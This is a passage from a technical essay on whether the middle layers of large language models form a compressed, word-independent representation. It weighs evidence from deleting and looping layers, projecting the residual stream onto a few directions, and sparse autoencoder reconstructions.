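Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share one representation space, separate from the spaces at the beginning and end. In Llama 2 13B, they found high cosine similarity among the streams at the middle layers and lower similarity between these and the streams at either end. Each layer makes only a small addition to the stream, so some similarity is inevitable, and the success of skipping and reordering layers is better evidence for a shared format. That success also fits poorly with the idea that the format keeps changing from words to concepts throughout the first half of the model.

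### Why reasoning suffers more

Mathematics is the main exception to this tolerance. Gromov et al. removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but the model lost its mathematical ability. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored zero on the GSM8K mathematics problems and on a programming test after layers were deleted or inserted.

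Removing layers can do less damage than this, depending on the layer and the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and found that mathematics and programming scores dropped sharply only for certain layers, which differed between Qwen and Mistral models. Scores for summarizing news articles stayed largely stable. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing one or two layers could make performance collapse on problems that require a long written solution, even when scores on knowledge questions held up.

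The same deletion can make a layer look redundant on one test and essential on another. This may be partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose a deletion leaves the most likely token unchanged 95% of the time, independently at each position. The chance that a 100-token solution has no changes is then $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many changes would be harmless, such as a synonym, but a wrong digit can make the later steps wrong. A summary is also long, but many different wordings of it can be good.

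Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, scores on the ARC science questions were also among those that fell most, and a multiple-choice question has no long solution in which errors could build up. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning depends on the order of steps within a single pass through the layers, while a task like HellaSwag needs only a rough sense of which things belong together.

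If that is right, a model's ability to keep doing well on easy benchmarks after losing middle layers is weak evidence about abstraction. The model could choose a plausible ending from general associations and still need the middle layers to apply a rule. This agrees with the earlier evidence that removing certain middle-layer attention heads harms performance on mathematics especially quickly.

### A change of role near mid-depth

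Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what each layer does for the layers after it, not only for the final answer. They ran ten GSM8K problems through the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, then skipped one layer $s$ and recorded how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } l = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

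As before, $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ adds to the stream, and the bar marks the run with a layer skipped. A value of 0 means that the skip did not change what layer $l$ added. They kept the largest value over all positions and problems so that a rarely used connection would still show up.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, although it still mattered for the prediction. When they skipped a layer only up to a certain token, most layers in the second half had hardly any influence on the tokens after it. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the second half mostly refines the prediction of the current token.

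Over most of the first half of the model, a layer's update had a negative cosine similarity with the residual stream, meaning that it pointed partly against what was already there. The similarity became positive after the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them.

The bottleneck account requires erasure up to the middle layers, so this result is among the more favourable to it. But a negative similarity doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost. If a layer's update is −0.1 times the residual stream, the vector shrinks to 90% of its length, and the next layer's normalization restores that length. Csordás and colleagues also warn that the interpretation is less reliable if features overlap in superposition. And strengthening features that are already present is different from unpacking concepts into words.

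Another test replaced the vector of a single token after a given layer with an average vector, removing both the wording and the meaning stored at that position. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about halfway through the layers, after which erasing any of them had minimal effect. By then, the model had apparently moved what it needed to the positions where it would write the answer. It could move information between positions in this way without reducing tokens to concepts.

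Csordás and colleagues also found that models did not use later layers more heavily for harder mathematics problems or questions with more steps. They saw no sign that the models solve parts of a problem in early layers and combine the results in later ones. This seems to conflict with a result from the newer Claude Opus 4.5, where the successive results of a calculation appeared at increasing depth. The findings come from different models and methods, and the Claude example is a single calculation, so neither establishes how common such sequences are.

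Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This result also supports comparing models by relative depth, and it suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

### Running the middle more than once

Running a block of different middle layers again can improve a model, although copies of one middle layer ruin it. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeatedly passed the residual stream through a chosen range of layers, blending its old and new versions to keep it stable. This gave modest but consistent improvements on several benchmarks without retraining.

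The gains can be larger when a model is trained to repeat layers. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), a specialized 28-layer model ran layers 9–17 several times, for a total of 55 layer passes. Accuracy on longer reasoning problems rose from 70.0% to 78.7%. Repeating each layer several times before moving to the next raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, so most of the benefit came from repeating the layers in sequence.

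The position of the block matters too. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) divided a model into six blocks of four layers and adapted one block at a time for repetition during the last phase of training. Layers 8–11 and 12–15 were usually the best blocks to repeat, and repeating layers 8–11 often gave the strongest results on reasoning.

Late layers respond differently. Lad and colleagues doubled each layer in a block of five, and the final prediction became more confident when the block was in the second half of the model. Benchmark scores improved for blocks about 80–90% of the way through the model, which fits the proposed sharpening stage.

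A middle block can work on its own output only if its first layer can use that output. If a model still works when a middle block is repeated, that favours gradual refinement within a shared format over a one-way conversion from word features to compressed concepts. The evidence is weaker if the model was trained with the repetition, because it could have learned to make the block's output usable as its input.

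### Why deletion leaves the stream intact

None of these changes directly tests whether the stream is compressed. With and without layer $l$, the next layer receives

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \Delta_l \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l$$

Deleting the layer removes $\Delta_l$ but leaves everything in $h_l$. In the sentence about Alice and Bob, if layer 5 has copied "Bob" to the position of "thanked", layer 14 can still read it there after layer 13 is deleted.

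If a model still works after a layer is deleted, it didn't need that layer's update. Neither side can use this result as evidence about compression, because it doesn't show how much information the residual stream held. Suppose that by layer 13 all the information a model needs lies in 20 directions. If layer 13 were deleted, layer 14 would receive the stream from layer 12, which would probably be almost as compact, and the model would work much as before. The result could be the same if the information lay in 2,000 directions.

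Much of a transformer's tolerance for losing layers probably comes from its residual connections, which carry the input past each layer. Veit et al. (2016) found that image networks with such connections kept working when layers were deleted, while networks without them did not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the experiment on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial.

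Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the entire residual stream with its average harms the model far more than replacing a single layer's output with its average. Like Elhage and colleagues, they call the stream a bottleneck, but that description applies to all layers, not just the middle ones.

### Keeping only the leading directions

A proper test would restrict the stream at one layer and let the rest of the model run normally. Let $\mu$ be the average activation and $U_k$ a matrix whose columns are $k$ directions of length 1, all at right angles. The intervention keeps only what lies along these directions:

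$$h \;\mapsto\; \mu + U_k U_k^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

One would then measure the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A rise of 0.69 means this probability has typically halved. If the middle layers hold a compact code, the smallest $k$ that keeps the rise below some limit should be lower there than in earlier or later layers.

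Choosing the directions with the most variance for $U_k$ can discard information the model needs, because variance doesn't measure how much a direction affects later layers. Suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and no effect on later layers, while another has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. Keeping only the first preserves 99% of the variance but loses the answer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to SliceGPT, which shrinks models by dropping the directions with the least activation energy and doesn't account for how later layers amplify or weaken the resulting error.

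Delisle and Tan ran part of the test in reverse, by removing single directions at one layer in each of eight models. The table shows how much cross-entropy rose relative to the unaltered model for five of them. "Fixed" means the stream's value along the leading direction was the same everywhere, and "position average" means the value depended only on the token's position in the text.

| Model | Leading direction fixed | Leading direction at position average | Second direction fixed | Random direction fixed |
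|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.87 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Llama clearly depends on its leading direction, since fixing the value along it raises the loss by 2.0. But using each position's average value instead removes the whole rise, so the direction seems to hold no text-specific information that the model needs. This is expected if the direction mainly reflects the massive activation at the first position. In Qwen, using position averages removes only part of the rise, perhaps because its massive activations also occur at positions that vary between texts.

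Gemma 2 2B, where the hint of a bottleneck first appeared, is the clearest example of a direction that accounts for much of the variance but that the model barely uses. Its leading direction holds 78% of the variance, yet holding that direction constant raises the loss by only 0.18. Replacing it with its average at each position instead removes nearly all of that increase. A projection onto the leading directions would therefore start with one that carries almost no information about the text.

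Small directions can also matter. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites Ding et al. (2021), who found that CKA, the similarity measure used in the vocabulary tests, could fail to detect the deletion of all but the ten leading components, even though probe accuracy dropped.

### Learning which directions to keep

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) comes closest to a full projection test. Kean and Boix-Adsera projected the residual stream at every token position, at 15 depths in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. They trained the directions $U_k$ to keep the model's answers to logic problems unchanged, instead of ranking directions by variance, and then looked for the smallest $k$ that worked.

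Each problem gave a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answered 1 if the conclusion followed and 2 if it didn't. For example, "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" and "The desk is pink" do not imply that the desk is cool.

The number of directions needed fell sharply with depth. Two were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, and one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. With everything else removed, the models still solved the logic problems almost as well as before, including problems that used invented words instead of English ones. When Kean and Boix-Adsera instead removed only these directions, accuracy on the logic problems fell to about chance, but the models largely kept their factual knowledge, memory and ability to multiply.

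This is good causal evidence that a compact representation in the middle layers can be independent of vocabulary. But each answer is a single yes or no, which needs only one direction once the model has worked out the answer. Probes at about the same depth could identify whether an argument was valid. The low number may therefore measure how compact the conclusion is, rather than how compactly the model represents the text that led to it.

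Keeping only the logic directions worked much less well on ordinary text. It greatly changed the model's predictions for a Wikipedia passage, so the rest of the stream still held information needed for those predictions. The number of directions generally decreased with depth, which makes sense for a task with a one-token answer, whereas the bottleneck account would predict a fall followed by a rise.

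*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It uses a small number of directions to approximate the prediction that can be read from a layer, but warns that the layer's vector can still occupy many more directions, which later layers and later tokens may use.

No published study appears to have projected the residual stream onto its leading directions at every depth and reported the resulting loss on ordinary text. That leaves no direct measurement of whether the middle layers need fewer directions than the layers before and after them.

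### Replacing the stream with an SAE's reconstruction

Researchers also restrict the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They replace the activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measure how much worse the model predicts. If the middle layers represent each token with fewer concepts, SAEs with the same number of active features at each layer should worsen predictions least there.

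Early results come from small models. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with a reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, a rise of 0.47 in cross-entropy. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the damage in GPT-2 Small increased steadily with depth, even towards the final layers, where the reconstructions became more accurate relative to the size of the activations.

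In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B. They trained SAEs for all 28 layers, with 16,000 or 65,000 features and a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Reconstructions of the first two layers (0 and 1) preserved most of the model's performance. Reconstructions of layers 2 to 4 preserved clearly less, and performance then gradually improved through to the last layer.

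The two models thus show opposite trends over most of their depth, and neither shows the least damage in the middle. He et al. suggest that features mix strongly in layers 2–4 and become more stable later. That would make an early transition, at roughly 10% of the depth, the hardest part to compress.

These curves also depend on how well the SAEs learned each layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the reconstructions captured a large share of the variance throughout, including where they harmed the model most. Similarly, *ReSAE* (2026) found that in Pythia-1.4B, a new type of SAE captured less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better. With ordinary SAEs, the effect of replacing four layers at once was also far from the sum of the effects of replacing each one separately, so single-layer results can't be added up to estimate how compressible the whole middle is.

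Depth also complicates the comparison, because an error introduced at layer 3 passes through many more layers than one at layer 23, and those layers can amplify or correct it. Adding random errors of the same size at each depth would provide a baseline. To test whether compression is linked to abstraction, researchers could give the restricted model two tasks, such as answering a question about a passage and repeating the passage word for word. If a restriction at mid-depth preserved the answers but disrupted the repetition, and the same restriction at other depths did not have this effect, the middle layers would have a compact code for meaning that is separate from the wording.
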